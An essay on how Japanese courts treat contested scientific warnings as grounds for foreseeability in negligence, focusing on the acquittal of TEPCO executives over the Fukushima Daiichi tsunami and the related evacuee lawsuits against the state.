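# When a contested scientific warning establishes foreseeability in Japanese negligence law

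## Criminal negligence in Japan and the Fukushima prosecution

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and tens of thousands of people lost their homes. The accident led to only one criminal trial, of three former TEPCO executives charged with negligence. The courts had to decide whether they could have foreseen a tsunami high enough to flood the plant. Much of the argument concerned the government's warning, in a July 2002 earthquake assessment, that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Other public bodies had never fully adopted that assessment.

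Japanese courts had long experience of negligence in factories, hospitals and railways, but were less familiar with contested scientific forecasts as evidence. Forecasts that artificial intelligence could cause mass death present a similar difficulty, since experts dispute them too and company executives would have to act on them.

### Article 211 of the Penal Code

The executives faced trial under Article 211 of the *Penal Code* (1907), which in Japanese Law Translation's English text applies to anyone who "fails to exercise due care required in the pursuit of social activities" and so causes death or injury. Lawyers usually call this offence professional negligence. It carries up to five years in prison or a fine of up to one million yen, as does gross negligence by anyone. Ordinary negligence carries only a fine, of up to 500,000 yen if the victim dies and 300,000 yen if the victim is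 injured.

According to the legal scholar Sato (佐藤) in *刑法二一一条一項における業務上過失及び重大な過失の概念*, courts and most scholars take "professional" to mean any act that a person does repeatedly by virtue of a position in social life and that endangers life or body. Even a hobby can count. Sato attributes this broad definition to the courts' need for a way to punish bad driving, since ordinary negligence carried a very light penalty and the provision on gross negligence came only after the war. Running a nuclear plant clearly fits the definition.

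Article 211 applies only to individuals. When the Japanese legislature wants to fine the company as well, it adds a clause saying so. A Ministry of Justice reference sheet, 法務省's *過失により人を死傷させた罪について*, prints one such clause, from the Fire Service Act, beside the Penal Code. Under that clause, the employer is also fined if an employee's carelessness lets dangerous materials escape and creates a risk of fire. Article 211 has no such clause, so TEPCO itself could not stand trial for the deaths, and the prosecution had to show what particular individuals could have foreseen and should have done.

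A failure to act can be enough for a criminal negligence conviction in Japan. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's English record, *Details of 2005 (A) 947* (2015), the court held a health ministry official guilty of causing death by leaving hazardous drug products on sale, because the official's post carried a duty to consult other departments and press the parties concerned to act. Senior executives can also be convicted. After a ski-tour bus plunged off a road at Karuizawa in January 2016 and 15 people died, the Nagano District Court convicted the bus company's president and its operations manager on 8 June 2023. Both men appealed. The criminal-law scholar Funayama (船山) discusses the judgment in *輸送安全を担う企業トップの過失犯*.

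### What the prosecution must prove

Negligence in Japanese law is a breach of a duty of care. In a note on the last of the Fukushima rulings, *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the criminal-law scholar Masahide Maeda, 前田 (2025), divides this duty into a duty to foresee the harm and a duty to avoid it. The duty to foresee presupposes foreseeability, because the law cannot require anyone to foresee what an ordinary person could not have foreseen. The duty to avoid presupposes that some step would have prevented the harm. The two duties also depend on each other, because a court may demand a precaution only if the danger was foreseeable enough to warrant it. This mattered a good deal in the Fukushima case, where the courts took the precaution in question to be shutting down the plant.

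The prosecution has to prove all this beyond reasonable doubt, and an official warning does not relieve it of that burden. Maeda quotes the Tokyo High Court on this point in an earlier note, *東電原発事故刑事控訴審* (前田, 2023). The court refused to presume that the 2002 assessment was right, and require the defence to disprove it, merely because a state body had issued it.

### Concrete foreseeability and the sense of unease

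Japanese lawyers have argued since the 1960s about how much a person must have been able to foresee to be negligent. The argument began with a case in which infants in western Japan fell ill in 1955 after drinking powdered milk from the Morinaga company. In *危惧感説の再検討*, a re-examination of the controversy, the legal scholar Shi (史, 2025) reports that 49 of them died and 725 suffered other harm. Morinaga's Tokushima factory had been adding industrial-grade disodium phosphate, bought from a local dealer, to make the powder dissolve better. After nine genuine deliveries, the dealer began to supply, under the same name, a crude imitation that was derived from alumina production waste and contained dangerous amounts of arsenic. The factory used it without testing it.

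Prosecutors charged the factory manager and the head of production. In 1963 the Tokushima District Court acquitted both, finding that nobody could have expected such a substitute and that the dealer had a good record. The Takamatsu High Court set the acquittals aside in 1966. It accepted that genuine disodium phosphate, even of the worst manufacture, would have been harmless. But it reasoned that wrong goods do sometimes arrive, and that anyone who puts into food a chemical made for some other purpose will feel a trace of unease. The court treated that unease as foresight of the danger. Precautions were also inexpensive, since the factory could have ordered a grade with a guaranteed specification or run a simple chemical test.

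An appeal to the Supreme Court failed in 1969, and the case returned to the Tokushima District Court, which in 1973 convicted only the head of production and sentenced him to three years. Its reasoning is the classic statement of the sense-of-unease theory (*kigukan-setsu*), which does not require that the accused could have foreseen how the harm would occur. It is enough that he could not dismiss the danger as non-existent, even if he could not have identified it.

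The criminal-law scholar Hideo Fujiki developed the theory. He said that he had drawn on the Takamatsu judgment and that the 1973 court had in turn adopted the main part of his account almost unchanged. In 1957 he had argued nearly the opposite, that a person who stores gunpowder does not foresee an explosion just by knowing that gunpowder explodes; he must be able to foresee the outside event that sets it off. By 1969 Fujiki had turned to dangers that science had not yet identified, such as the side effects of new drugs. He now argued that anyone who ventures into unknown territory knows that something may go wrong, and that fairness requires proportionate precautions so that the victims do not bear all the harm from other people's experiments.

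The 1973 court accepted that vague unease would normally justify only light precautions, but it held that the burden of precaution must grow where the worst outcome is a huge explosion, a train disaster or mass poisoning. The prosecution would have had a far easier case if the Fukushima courts had applied that rule.

Long before the Fukushima prosecution, Japanese courts had rejected the theory that vague unease about a danger is enough for criminal negligence. The leading judgment, from 1976, concerns an operation on a two-year-old at Hokkaido University's hospital. A nurse connected the two cables of an electric scalpel the wrong way round. An electrocardiograph was also running, and its earth connection completed a new circuit through the child's leg, burning it so severely that the child lost the lower leg. The Sapporo High Court (札幌高等裁判所) held that unease without definite content cannot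 support guilt, because the crime would then have no limits. The accused must have been able to foresee a specific result of the kind the statute punishes and the basic part of the causal course leading to it. Judges test this by asking what an ordinary person in the same position and circumstances could have foreseen.

The nurse still lost her appeal. She knew that some cables would fit the wrong socket, and after five years of assisting at operations she was in a position to know that the machine drives current through the patient's body. An ordinary theatre nurse could foresee an abnormal current and an injury from this. She did not have to foresee the type of injury or understand the physics. Medical staff had never heard of such an accident, which counted towards leniency (the fine was 50,000 yen) but made no difference to her guilt. A harm can therefore be concretely foreseeable even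 if nobody has heard of it happening before.

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a fire in a railway tunnel. A contractor joining power cables left out one of two types of earthing plate, and over a long period stray current charred a conducting path through a connector until the connector caught fire. The court decided on 20 December 2000 that the contractor could foresee a fire even if he could not foresee the charred path, according to its own summary, which the lawyer Nakayama, 中山 (2023), reproduces in *鉄道トンネル内における電力ケーブルの接続工事を施工した業者につきトンネル内での火災発生の予見可能性が認められた事例*.

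Concrete foreseeability is thus less strict than its name suggests. The test disregards much of the detail but requires a link between what the accused could know and the injury that followed. That link exists when current passes through a human body, but hardly when a supplier occasionally mixes up goods. Several of the scholars whom Shi cites have criticised the milk judgments on this ground, because knowing that suppliers sometimes deliver the wrong goods does not lead anyone to expect infants to die.

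The Supreme Court's decision of 12 June 2017 shows how difficult the test can be to meet in a case against senior managers. In 2005, a train derailed on a curve of JR West's Fukuchiyama line, killing 106 people. According to Maeda, the argument for guilt was that management knew a train would overturn if it entered a curve much too fast. The court found this insufficient because the law did not require automatic braking equipment on curves, most railways had not installed it there, and nobody at JR West had regarded this curve as more dangerous than the others.

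Some scholars still defend parts of the sense-of-unease theory. Makoto Ida argues that even a slight chance of harm can justify a precaution that costs little. Takaaki Matsumiya argues that unease triggers a duty to gather information, and would convict only if that information would have made the danger concrete. Maeda has opposed the theory since the 1970s, when he objected that almost everything people do in a modern society causes some unease. He believes that the Fukushima prosecution ultimately rested on the theory, and he reads the Supreme Court's 2025 decision as confirmation that unease is not enough. His reading fits the outcome, though the decision does not mention the theory by name. The judges asked whether the available information would have made the executives aware of a "realistic possibility" (*genjitsuteki na kanosei*) of a tsunami above the level of the site.

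### The charge against the three executives

The Supreme Court's decision, *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (最高裁判所, 2025), contains the fullest short statement of the charge. Tsunehisa Katsumata was TEPCO's president from October 2002 and its chairman from June 2008. Ichiro Takekuro headed the nuclear division from 2005 and became a vice president in 2007. Sakae Muto was Takekuro's deputy in the division and became its head and a vice president in June 2010. According to the prosecution, all three shared responsibility for operating the plant safely.

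The plant's main buildings stood on ground 10 m above the construction datum for the port of Onahama. The charge alleged that the executives could have foreseen a tsunami higher than that ground, flooding of the turbine buildings, a loss of power and cooling, and an explosion. It alleged that they therefore had a duty to take protective measures, but kept the plant running without them. The courts considered whether the executives could have foreseen a tsunami above the 10-metre ground, not whether anyone could have foreseen a magnitude 9.0 earthquake. Since 2008, TEPCO had held a calculation, based on the 2002 assessment, that showed a tsunami exceeding that height.

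The tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the power supply, so reactors 1 to 3 could no longer cool their cores, which keep producing heat after shutdown. The water level in the reactors fell, and the exposed fuel casings reacted, producing large amounts of hydrogen. The gas ignited and blew reactor buildings apart.

The explosion at reactor 1 on 12 March injured three people, and the one at reactor 3 on 14 March injured ten more. The charge also covered 44 deaths. Forty-three of these people died after evacuations with long journeys and waits, and the other was a hospital patient who died because the doctors had to leave and treatment stopped. Most of the 44 were old and already ill, and Newsday describes them as coming from a local hospital and a nursing home. The charge did not allege that radiation had killed anyone.

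### The course of the case

Public prosecutors had declined to bring the case, but a panel of citizens with the power to review such decisions overrode them, and court-appointed lawyers, the designated attorneys, prosecuted in their place. The courts ruled as follows:

- 19 September 2019, Tokyo District Court: all three executives acquitted.
- 18 January 2023, Tokyo High Court: appeal dismissed, acquittals upheld.
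- 5 March 2025, Supreme Court: final appeal dismissed, acquittals of Takekuro and Muto upheld.

Katsumata died in October 2024. The case against him ended in dismissal that November, a Supreme Court spokesman told AFP, whose report Arab News published as *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025).

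## What the 2002 earthquake assessment said and how it led to a 15.7-metre estimate

The case against the three executives rested mainly on a TEPCO subsidiary's 2008 calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.707 m at Fukushima Daiichi, more than 5 m above the ground on which the main buildings stood. The subsidiary took an earthquake from the government's 2002 assessment and calculated the tsunami using a method that civil engineers had published earlier that year. The engineers had not placed any such earthquake off Fukushima.

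### One zone along the trench

The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (the Earthquake Headquarters) is a body within Japan's science ministry. On 31 July 2002, its Earthquake Research Committee published *三陸沖から房総沖にかけての地震活動の長期評価について* (the 2002 assessment). The committee was estimating the long-term probabilities of large offshore earthquakes around Japan, partly for a national map of expected shaking, and had already covered two other areas.

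At the Japan Trench, the Pacific plate slides under the plate that carries Japan's main island. Most large earthquakes there happen when the boundary between the plates slips. The committee divided the sea floor from northern Sanriku, in the north-east of the island, to Boso, near Tokyo, into zones. One zone ran along the trench for about 800 km, past Fukushima, and extended about 70 km from the trench axis towards the land.

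The committee was concerned here with tsunami earthquakes, in which the fault slips more slowly than usual, so that people on land may feel only weak shaking before a very large wave arrives. It measured them by tsunami magnitude, which seismologists calculate from the heights of the waves along the coast. This makes it useful for earthquakes that happened before there were instruments to record them. The committee counted three in the zone since the early seventeenth century:

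| Date | Location | Tsunami magnitude | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 1611 | off Sanriku | 8.4 | 5,000 |
| 4 November 1677 | off Boso | 8.0 | 540 |
| 15 June 1896 | off Sanriku | 8.2 | 22,000 |

The 2002 assessment did not use older records because they probably miss some earthquakes. It also left out a comparable 1933 earthquake off Sanriku, which broke the Pacific plate itself rather than the boundary between the plates.

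None of the three earthquakes occurred off Fukushima. The only earthquakes the committee knew of in a separate zone off the Fukushima coast were a cluster of about magnitude 7.4 in November 1938, which killed one person.

The committee explained in a few lines why it extended the danger to Fukushima. Simulations of the 1611 and 1896 tsunamis had placed both earthquakes close to the trench axis, and the committee took their faults to be about 200 km long and 50 km wide. With so few examples, it could not conclude that earthquakes of this type happen only off Sanriku. It therefore assumed they could happen anywhere near the trench where the plate boundary has the same structure, and said it could not specify where. It expected the next one to have a tsunami magnitude of about 8.2, like the 1896 earthquake.

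Most of this reasoning is about the lack of grounds for ruling Fukushima out. The committee's positive reason for including it was the shared structure of the plate boundary, and the passage cites no study to support that.

The committee also put a warning on the first page. It wrote that it had used the best method and the latest knowledge, but that data on past earthquakes were insufficient, so the probabilities and magnitudes contained errors that users should keep in mind when planning for disasters. According to the Tokyo High Court's judgment (東京高等裁判所, 2023), the designated attorneys argued at trial that the Cabinet Office had asked for this warning for administrative rather than scientific reasons.

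### How the committee arrived at 20%

Three tsunami earthquakes in 400 years is a rate of 0.0075 a year, or about one every 133 years. To turn that rate into a probability, the committee had to decide whether the earthquakes followed a cycle. The three had not struck the same place repeatedly, so it used a Poisson process, in which the chance is the same every year, however long ago the last earthquake was. Off northern Sanriku, by contrast, four large earthquakes had struck roughly the same place at intervals of 86 to 112 years. The committee thought those did follow a cycle, so it let their probability rise with the time since the last one.

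In a Poisson process with an average interval of T years, the chance that no earthquake happens in t years is exp(−t/T). The chance of at least one in 30 years is therefore:

1 − exp(−30/133) ≈ 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, or about 20%.

This is the committee's published figure for the whole zone. It also published a figure for any one stretch of 200 km, the length of the 1896 fault. Such a stretch is a quarter of the zone, so the committee gave it a quarter of the earthquakes, or one in about 530 years:

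1 − exp(−30/530) ≈ 0.055, or about 5.5%.

The committee published "about 6%". The difference is only due to rounding. The exact interval of 533 years gives 5.47%, which rounds down to 5%, whereas the committee's rounded interval of 530 years gives 5.50%, which just rounds up to 6%.

These probabilities are based on only three earthquakes. If one of them was wrongly included, the zone's 30-year probability would fall from 20% to about 14%, and one more earthquake would raise it to about 26%.

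The 6% figure for a single stretch has a more serious weakness. Dividing by four is correct only if the earthquakes are equally likely everywhere along the trench, which the experts disputed. If they could happen only off Sanriku and Boso, the zone as a whole would still have a 20% chance, but the chance off Fukushima would be zero. The calculation therefore adds no support to the claim that one could strike anywhere along the trench. The 6% figure is also not the probability that the plant would flood, because the height of the water there depends on exactly where and how the fault slips. Estimating that height required a different method.

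### The civil engineers' method

The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE, 土木学会) had published such a method in February 2002, five months before the assessment, in *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan*, prepared by its Tsunami Evaluation Subcommittee. Until the 1990s, plant designers had prepared for the largest tsunami on record and for those that known active undersea faults might cause. JSCE attributes the later change in approach to a tsunami that struck south-west Hokkaido in 1993. In 1998 the government issued guidance that planners should consider the largest tsunami conceivable under current knowledge, compare it with the largest on record, and design for whichever was higher at the coast.

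The method works as follows:

1. Engineers pick the past tsunamis that affected the site most and describe each earthquake with a fault model, which specifies the position, size, angle and slip of the fault. They check that a computer simulation with this model reproduces the recorded wave heights.
2. They set up standard fault models for the earthquakes that could happen in each source area.
3. They vary the uncertain features of these models within a reasonable range, such as the depth and angle of the fault, and run a large number of simulations. JSCE calls this a "parametric study".
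4. They take the simulated tsunami that raises the water most at the site and add the mean high tide. The result is the design water level.
5. They check that the design tsunami is higher than the past tsunamis at the site, and that the simulated tsunamis together exceed all the recorded heights nearby.

JSCE reported that tsunamis chosen in this way were on average twice as high as the historical ones, so the method has a considerable margin for error in how a fault slips. But that margin does not make up for a source the engineers left out. According to the High Court, the method had source areas along the Japan Trench off Sanriku and off Boso but none between them, off Fukushima and Ibaraki. No tsunami-causing earthquake had occurred there in 400 years, so the engineers had no reliable wave heights from which to build a fault model. They had also noted large differences between the northern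 and southern parts of the trench.

In principle, the method's wording was broad enough to close this gap. It required engineers to assess tsunamis from any earthquake near a plate boundary whose future occurrence they could not deny, which is close to the Earthquake Research Committee's reason for including Fukushima. But it also allowed them to limit the sources to particular places based on past earthquakes. The High Court read the two passages together and concluded that the method covered only earthquakes that were fairly certain to happen, judging by the historical record. This is a narrow reading of "cannot deny", though it fits the map of sources the engineers attached.

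The society (土木学会) explained after the accident that its method does not produce a tsunami height for any site by itself, because users must choose the earthquake source and other conditions from the latest knowledge. The method was a committee report, and the society did not oblige operators to follow it. On this account, TEPCO was free to add a source off Fukushima whenever it thought the science justified one. In practice, the method had more authority than this suggests. The High Court found that it was the only reliable method of its kind at the time and that safety reviews of reactors relied on it. In the preface to the revised edition, *原子力発電所の津波評価技術 2016* (2016), the society's engineers acknowledged that the tsunami height assumed for Fukushima Daiichi had drawn on the 2002 method and that they had been criticised for it. They wrote that they had to accept their lack of knowledge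 and immature judgment.

Using the tsunami sources specified in the method, TEPCO calculated a maximum water level of 5.7 m, more than 4 m below the ground at the main buildings. All heights here are measured from the Onahama construction datum.

### From 5.7 m to 15.7 m

TEPCO knew of the 2002 assessment from the start but did not add the earthquake source it described to the design calculation. In August 2002 its civil engineering group, which was responsible for tsunami heights, told the nuclear regulator that it would deal with the assessment through JSCE's planned research on tsunami probabilities. A trial analysis in 2004 gave equal weight to two views, that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and that they could not happen off Fukushima. On that basis, a tsunami would exceed 10 m at reactors 1 to 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years. The High Court thought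 the technique was too undeveloped to treat this result as established.

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, revised its guideline to require that reactors withstand even very rare tsunamis, if it was appropriate to assume that they might occur during the plant's life. The regulator then asked operators to check their existing reactors against the revised guideline. TEPCO's civil engineers expected the experts reviewing this seismic recheck to ask about the 2002 assessment, and in January 2008 they commissioned TEPCO's subsidiary Toden Sekkei (東電設計) to calculate the assessment's effect.

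The subsidiary took the fault model of the 1896 earthquake, with a magnitude of 8.3, and placed it along the plate boundary from off Kinkasan, in Miyagi Prefecture, to off Boso, a range that includes the sea off Fukushima. It then varied the model's details as the civil engineers' method required and took the worst result, a water level of 15.707 m at the southern edge of the site. TEPCO received this figure in March 2008 according to the High Court, or around April according to a supplementary opinion in the Supreme Court's decision. In April the subsidiary also calculated that if TEPCO built a vertical wall around the main site, the water would pile up against it to 19.933 m.

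The estimate nearly tripled because the engineers had put a known type of earthquake in a new place. The 15.7 m figure was the worst result they obtained when they assumed an earthquake like that of 1896 there, and they did not attach a probability to it. In the simulation, the sea came in mainly from the south and was only about 1 m deep at the main points of the turbine buildings of reactors 1 to 3. Even that depth was serious because those buildings held the emergency power equipment.

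It is doubtful whether the committee meant anyone to use the 1896 fault in this way. It had used the 1896 earthquake as its guide to the size of the next one, but the High Court thought that the words "similar earthquakes" could cover all three on the list. In August 2008, the subsidiary used a fault model based on the 1677 earthquake instead and obtained 13.552 m. Both estimates exceeded 10 m, and both assumed a source where the civil engineers had placed none.

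### Muto's meetings of 10 June and 31 July 2008

Muto was still Takekuro's deputy in the summer of 2008. On 10 June, staff briefed him and asked him to decide whether the seismic recheck should include the 2002 assessment and, if so, how TEPCO should protect the plant. The staff, whose names the judgments leave out, included the head of the department that managed the nuclear facilities and members of the civil engineering group.

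They told him that the existing estimate of the tsunami's height was 5.7 m, that the new one was 15.7 m, and that the water would reach roughly 20 m against a wall. They also showed him estimates of how often a tsunami would exceed certain heights at reactor 6, which stood on higher ground. It would exceed 10 m there once every 10,000 to 100,000 years, and 13 m once every 100,000 to a million years. These frequency estimates drew on a survey in which seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench.

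The staff said that the assessment gave no clear grounds for its choice of zone and was not reliable, and that nobody had found evidence of a past tsunami from the trench off Fukushima. But they also said that experts involved in reviewing the recheck wanted the assessment included, so TEPCO would probably have to include it. TEPCO had already assumed an earthquake along the trench off Fukushima to allow for uncertainty about shaking. It now had to decide whether to assume one for tsunamis as well, and leaving it out would be inconsistent.

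The staff said an offshore breakwater might greatly reduce the flooding, but they had not yet established whether TEPCO could build one or obtain the permits. The final report on the recheck was due in June 2009, and the company would have to explain publicly why the works were unfinished. Muto asked for a more detailed explanation of the probabilities and told the staff to study the necessary countermeasures.

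When they met again on 31 July, the breakwater looked less attractive. Building it and extending the existing one would lower the water by only 1 to 2 m on the 4-metre ground by the sea, where the emergency seawater pumps stood. It would cost tens of billions of yen and take at least about four years from the decision, so it could not be finished before the middle of 2012. The staff added that a calculation based on the 1677 earthquake might give a lower figure and that Japan's nuclear operators had no common position on earthquakes along the trench.

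Muto then decided to refer the question to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE). He said that because the reliability of the assessment's earthquake source was in doubt, specialists should examine it and TEPCO should not judge it alone. TEPCO would complete the recheck with the existing method, ask JSCE to study tsunami earthquakes on the Pacific side, and take any measures the study showed were necessary. He also told the staff to explain this plan to outside experts and ask for their views.

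The designated attorneys argued that the civil engineers had strongly recommended protective works at these meetings, and that Muto had accepted their doubts about the assessment without checking them. The High Court found no such strong recommendation. It noted that the same engineers had told Muto the assessment was unreliable, that he had questioned them about it, as his position required, and that TEPCO left technical questions to the responsible department in the first instance.

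The court's account is convincing on what the staff told Muto about the assessment's reliability, but less so on the expert reviewers. The court explained that the staff expected the assessment to matter in the review because a government body had issued it, not because they considered an 1896-type earthquake off Fukushima a realistic prospect. However, Muto heard that some experts wanted TEPCO to take the assessment into account, which was a reason to take it seriously whatever his staff thought. His plan also left the plant without additional protection against a 15.7-metre tsunami while the study continued.

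The staff carried out the plan. The outside experts made some comments but ultimately did not object. In December 2008, one of them told TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to set the assessment aside, and suggested searching for old tsunami deposits along the Fukushima coast. TEPCO conducted a survey between December 2009 and March 2010. JSCE's subcommittee was still discussing the calculation method on 2 March 2011, nine days before the disaster. The High Court found no evidence that anyone had given Muto a specific report on the study's progress or told him of the 13.552 m result.

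### What Takekuro and Katsumata knew

The attorneys tried to show that all three executives had known of the problem earlier. After an earthquake shut down TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in July 2007, the three attended regular meetings on the company's response and the recheck at Fukushima. The papers for the meeting of 16 February 2008 included a proposal to raise the assumed tsunami height to "7.7 m or more". A TEPCO manager told prosecutors that those present had approved this and had thereby adopted the 2002 assessment. The courts were not persuaded, because the meeting notes contained no record of a discussion of tsunamis, the subsidiary had only just begun its calculation, and in May a member of the civil engineering group told other power companies that TEPCO had not yet decided its position.

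Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the nuclear division, learned of the issue in early August 2008, when Muto told him that the calculation had produced a high water level, that parts of the assessment were hard to understand, and that JSCE would study it before TEPCO began any works. Takekuro did not object. He heard the figure of 15.7 m in April or May 2009, after asking the department head about a remark made at a meeting that February. The department head also told him that the assessment gave no specific grounds for claiming that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere in the zone, that the Earthquake Headquarters itself had given this claim a low confidence grade, and that JSCE's study would take several years. Takekuro told him to prepare the necessary measures once the outcome became clearer.

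Tsunehisa Katsumata, by then TEPCO's chairman, knew much less. He had attended the same meeting, on 11 February 2009, at which the department head mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of around 14 m could come. The court thought this might have referred to the 13.552 m result. Nobody explained the basis of the remark to Katsumata, and the court found that he had not been told of the 2002 assessment's claim. The attorneys argued that he did know of it, and that if he had followed up the remark, he could have foreseen a tsunami above the 10-metre ground.

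## The view that the assessment was enough to require action

On this view, TEPCO and its regulator had to act once the government's earthquake experts concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima, even though other experts disagreed. The designated attorneys argued this in the criminal courts and lost. Judges in several civil cases accepted it, as did one of the four Supreme Court justices who ruled on evacuees' claims against the state in 2022.

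### The designated attorneys' case

On appeal, the attorneys argued that the 2002 assessment deserved trust as "the state's unified view" even if some experts objected. The Earthquake Headquarters, which issued it, was a special organ of government created by statute. Its experts evaluated earthquakes on scientific grounds alone, without considering what precautions would cost. They based the assessment on the three known tsunami earthquakes in the zone and the shared structure of the plate boundary. The attorneys said a court should accept the assessment unless special circumstances cast doubt on its reliability.

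They did not think the disagreement among experts was such a circumstance. The seismologists and tsunami engineers who held other views belonged to the Earthquake Headquarters' own panels or to the relevant academic societies, but had not clearly criticised the assessment there. The attorneys said these experts' theories explained only some tsunami earthquakes. Nobody asked the committee to redraw the zone when it revised the assessment in 2009, and its 2019 revision still said that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere near the trench.

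In March 2003 the committee also graded its confidence in its judgments of where these earthquakes could happen and how probable they were, giving both a C, meaning "slightly low". The attorneys read the grade for location as an admission that nobody could tell where in the zone the next earthquake would strike, not as doubt about the zone itself.

The trial judges had decided how reliable and specific the information had to be based on what society would accept, which they inferred mainly from regulations and official guidelines. The attorneys objected that reliability is a purely scientific question. They said that if public attitudes counted at all, the judges should have considered the ordinary person's wish for absolute safety at nuclear plants. They also complained that the judges had given weight to TEPCO's duty to supply electricity without examining how a shutdown would have affected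 the supply.

These arguments are hard to reconcile. If reliability is purely a scientific question, the committee's place in government adds nothing to it, and judges would have to weigh the seismology themselves. Official status is still useful evidence of how the experts worked, because a conclusion that many of them have examined and approved is more likely to be sound than one person's opinion. But then the low grade and any objections made during the discussions are evidence too.

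The attorneys' call for caution had firmer legal support. In a 1992 case about the Ikata nuclear plant, the Supreme Court said that reactor safety law aims to ensure that serious disasters never happen. The 2006 guideline required protection even against very rare tsunamis. From these, the attorneys inferred that operators had to prevent any release of radioactive material caused by a natural disaster that could reasonably be predicted using the latest science.

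They backed this with figures. In April 2006 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission set goals for power reactors of core damage no more than about once in 10,000 years and containment failure no more than about once in 100,000 years. TEPCO's trial analysis of 2004 had estimated that a tsunami above 10 m would occur slightly less than once in 100,000 years. The attorneys argued that engineers could not neglect such a frequency and that TEPCO should have started protective works at that point. The figure just met the containment goal, but the analysis had given the 2002 assessment only half the weight. At full weight the frequency could have been up to twice as high, which would have missed that goal.

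### Why the attorneys asked for a shutdown

The attorneys argued that the executives should have ordered protective works and proposed to TEPCO's managing committee and board that the reactors stop until the works were complete. A sea wall would take a long time, but the attorneys thought the company could have carried out other works in parallel and finished them fairly quickly. They said that a study group run by the nuclear regulator and a government safety organisation had already discussed, in May 2006, how a tsunami spilling onto the 10-metre ground could cut off all power. TEPCO had previously responded to higher tsunami estimates with physical measures, and the attorneys called its failure to start any after the 15.7 m result extremely anomalous.

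The trial judges had asked whether the danger was foreseeable enough to justify a shutdown. The attorneys wanted a lower threshold, under which the danger need only be foreseeable enough to justify a sea wall. They reasoned that a plant that needs a wall and has none is impermissibly dangerous, so its operator must shut it down until the wall is built.

Under this reasoning, the evidence needed to require an ordinary precaution is also enough to require the most drastic one, a shutdown. That holds only if nothing else could have made the plant safe enough to run during construction, but the attorneys also argued that quicker works were available. Before the trial began, they had committed themselves to arguing for a shutdown by telling the court that they did not intend to argue that completing the works would by itself have avoided the accident.

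The attorneys also objected to Muto's decision to wait for JSCE. They argued that the executives, having referred the question to JSCE, had a duty to keep track of the study. If the executives had done so, they would have learned that by 7 December 2010 the engineers had in effect agreed to assume that an earthquake like the one in 1677 could occur off Fukushima, and would have realised that the 13.552 m estimate was well founded. The attorneys distinguished the JR West derailment case on the ground that tsunamis fell within the executives' own responsibilities and that the executives had taken no measures at all.

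The date weakens this argument, because December 2010 was only three months before the disaster, too late to build a sea wall. Knowledge gained then could have prevented the accident only if TEPCO had shut down the reactors or quickly improvised some protection.

### The Sendai High Court and the evacuees' claims

The evacuees could obtain compensation from TEPCO without proving negligence, because Japan's nuclear compensation law makes an operator liable regardless of fault. To recover from the state as well, they had to show that the minister of economy, trade and industry should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. The Electricity Business Act allowed the minister to order repairs, alterations or a temporary shutdown if a plant did not meet the technical standards. The minister's inaction would be illegal if it was extremely unreasonable in the circumstances.

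The Sendai High Court ruled for the evacuees on 30 September 2020. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022) summarizes the High Court's reasoning. The High Court reasoned that after the 2002 assessment appeared, the minister could have had TEPCO calculate the tsunami it implied, and so could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the ground at the plant by the end of 2002 at the latest. It held that the minister should have used the power to give orders by the end of 2006, and that the failure to do so from then on was illegal.

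They inferred foreseeability from the assessment because the minister could have requested a calculation based on it. TEPCO's subsidiary needed only about three months to produce the 15.7 m estimate in 2008. This reasoning did not require the minister to believe that such an earthquake was probable or that seismologists agreed about it.

The judges also presumed, in the evacuees' favor, that an order would have prevented the accident. They did so because the evacuees had described reasonably specific precautions and the state had not shown on good evidence that the accident would have happened anyway.

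The appeal judges in another evacuee case had also found that the minister could have recognised the danger from the 2002 assessment. According to the Supreme Court's companion ruling, they thought TEPCO or the regulator would probably have seen that it would be hard to keep the water out with a wall alone. In their view, TEPCO would then have made the main buildings watertight as well, and the plant would have kept its power.

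### The Supreme Court's 3–1 decision

On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court reversed both rulings by three votes to one. The majority concluded that the accident would probably have happened even if the minister had relied on the 2002 assessment and given an order. They did not decide whether the assessment made the tsunami foreseeable.

Before 2011, Japanese nuclear operators protected plants from tsunamis by keeping the site dry. The majority thought TEPCO would therefore have built a sea wall high enough for the tsunami in the 2008 calculation. They considered that calculation reasonable and described it as corresponding to "the worst scenario imaginable of the time". They found no sign that experts had thought a wall inadequate, so they did not assume TEPCO would also have made its buildings watertight.

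They then compared the predicted tsunami with the real one:

| | 2008 calculation or 2002 assessment | 11 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami magnitude | about 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Greatest depth near the main buildings | about 2.6 m | about 5.5 m |
| Where water came onto the 10-metre ground | the south-east | the east and south-east |

A wall designed for the calculated tsunami would probably have stood mainly on the south-east side. The majority thought that, even with a safety margin, it would have let in a great deal of water in 2011.

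In praising the 2008 calculation, the majority accepted that the engineers had calculated sensibly from the assumption they were given. It did not say that the minister or TEPCO had to adopt that assumption, so the praise was not support for the assessment.

Hiroyuki Kanno, one of two justices in the majority who added their own opinions, wrote that TEPCO and the state now seemed "excessively slow" in examining the assessment and considering protective measures. However, the 2011 earthquake was equivalent to more than 20 earthquakes of the size the committee had expected. He said the state could at most have foreseen the smaller tsunami, and he did not think it could be liable for one that was much larger and came from a different direction.

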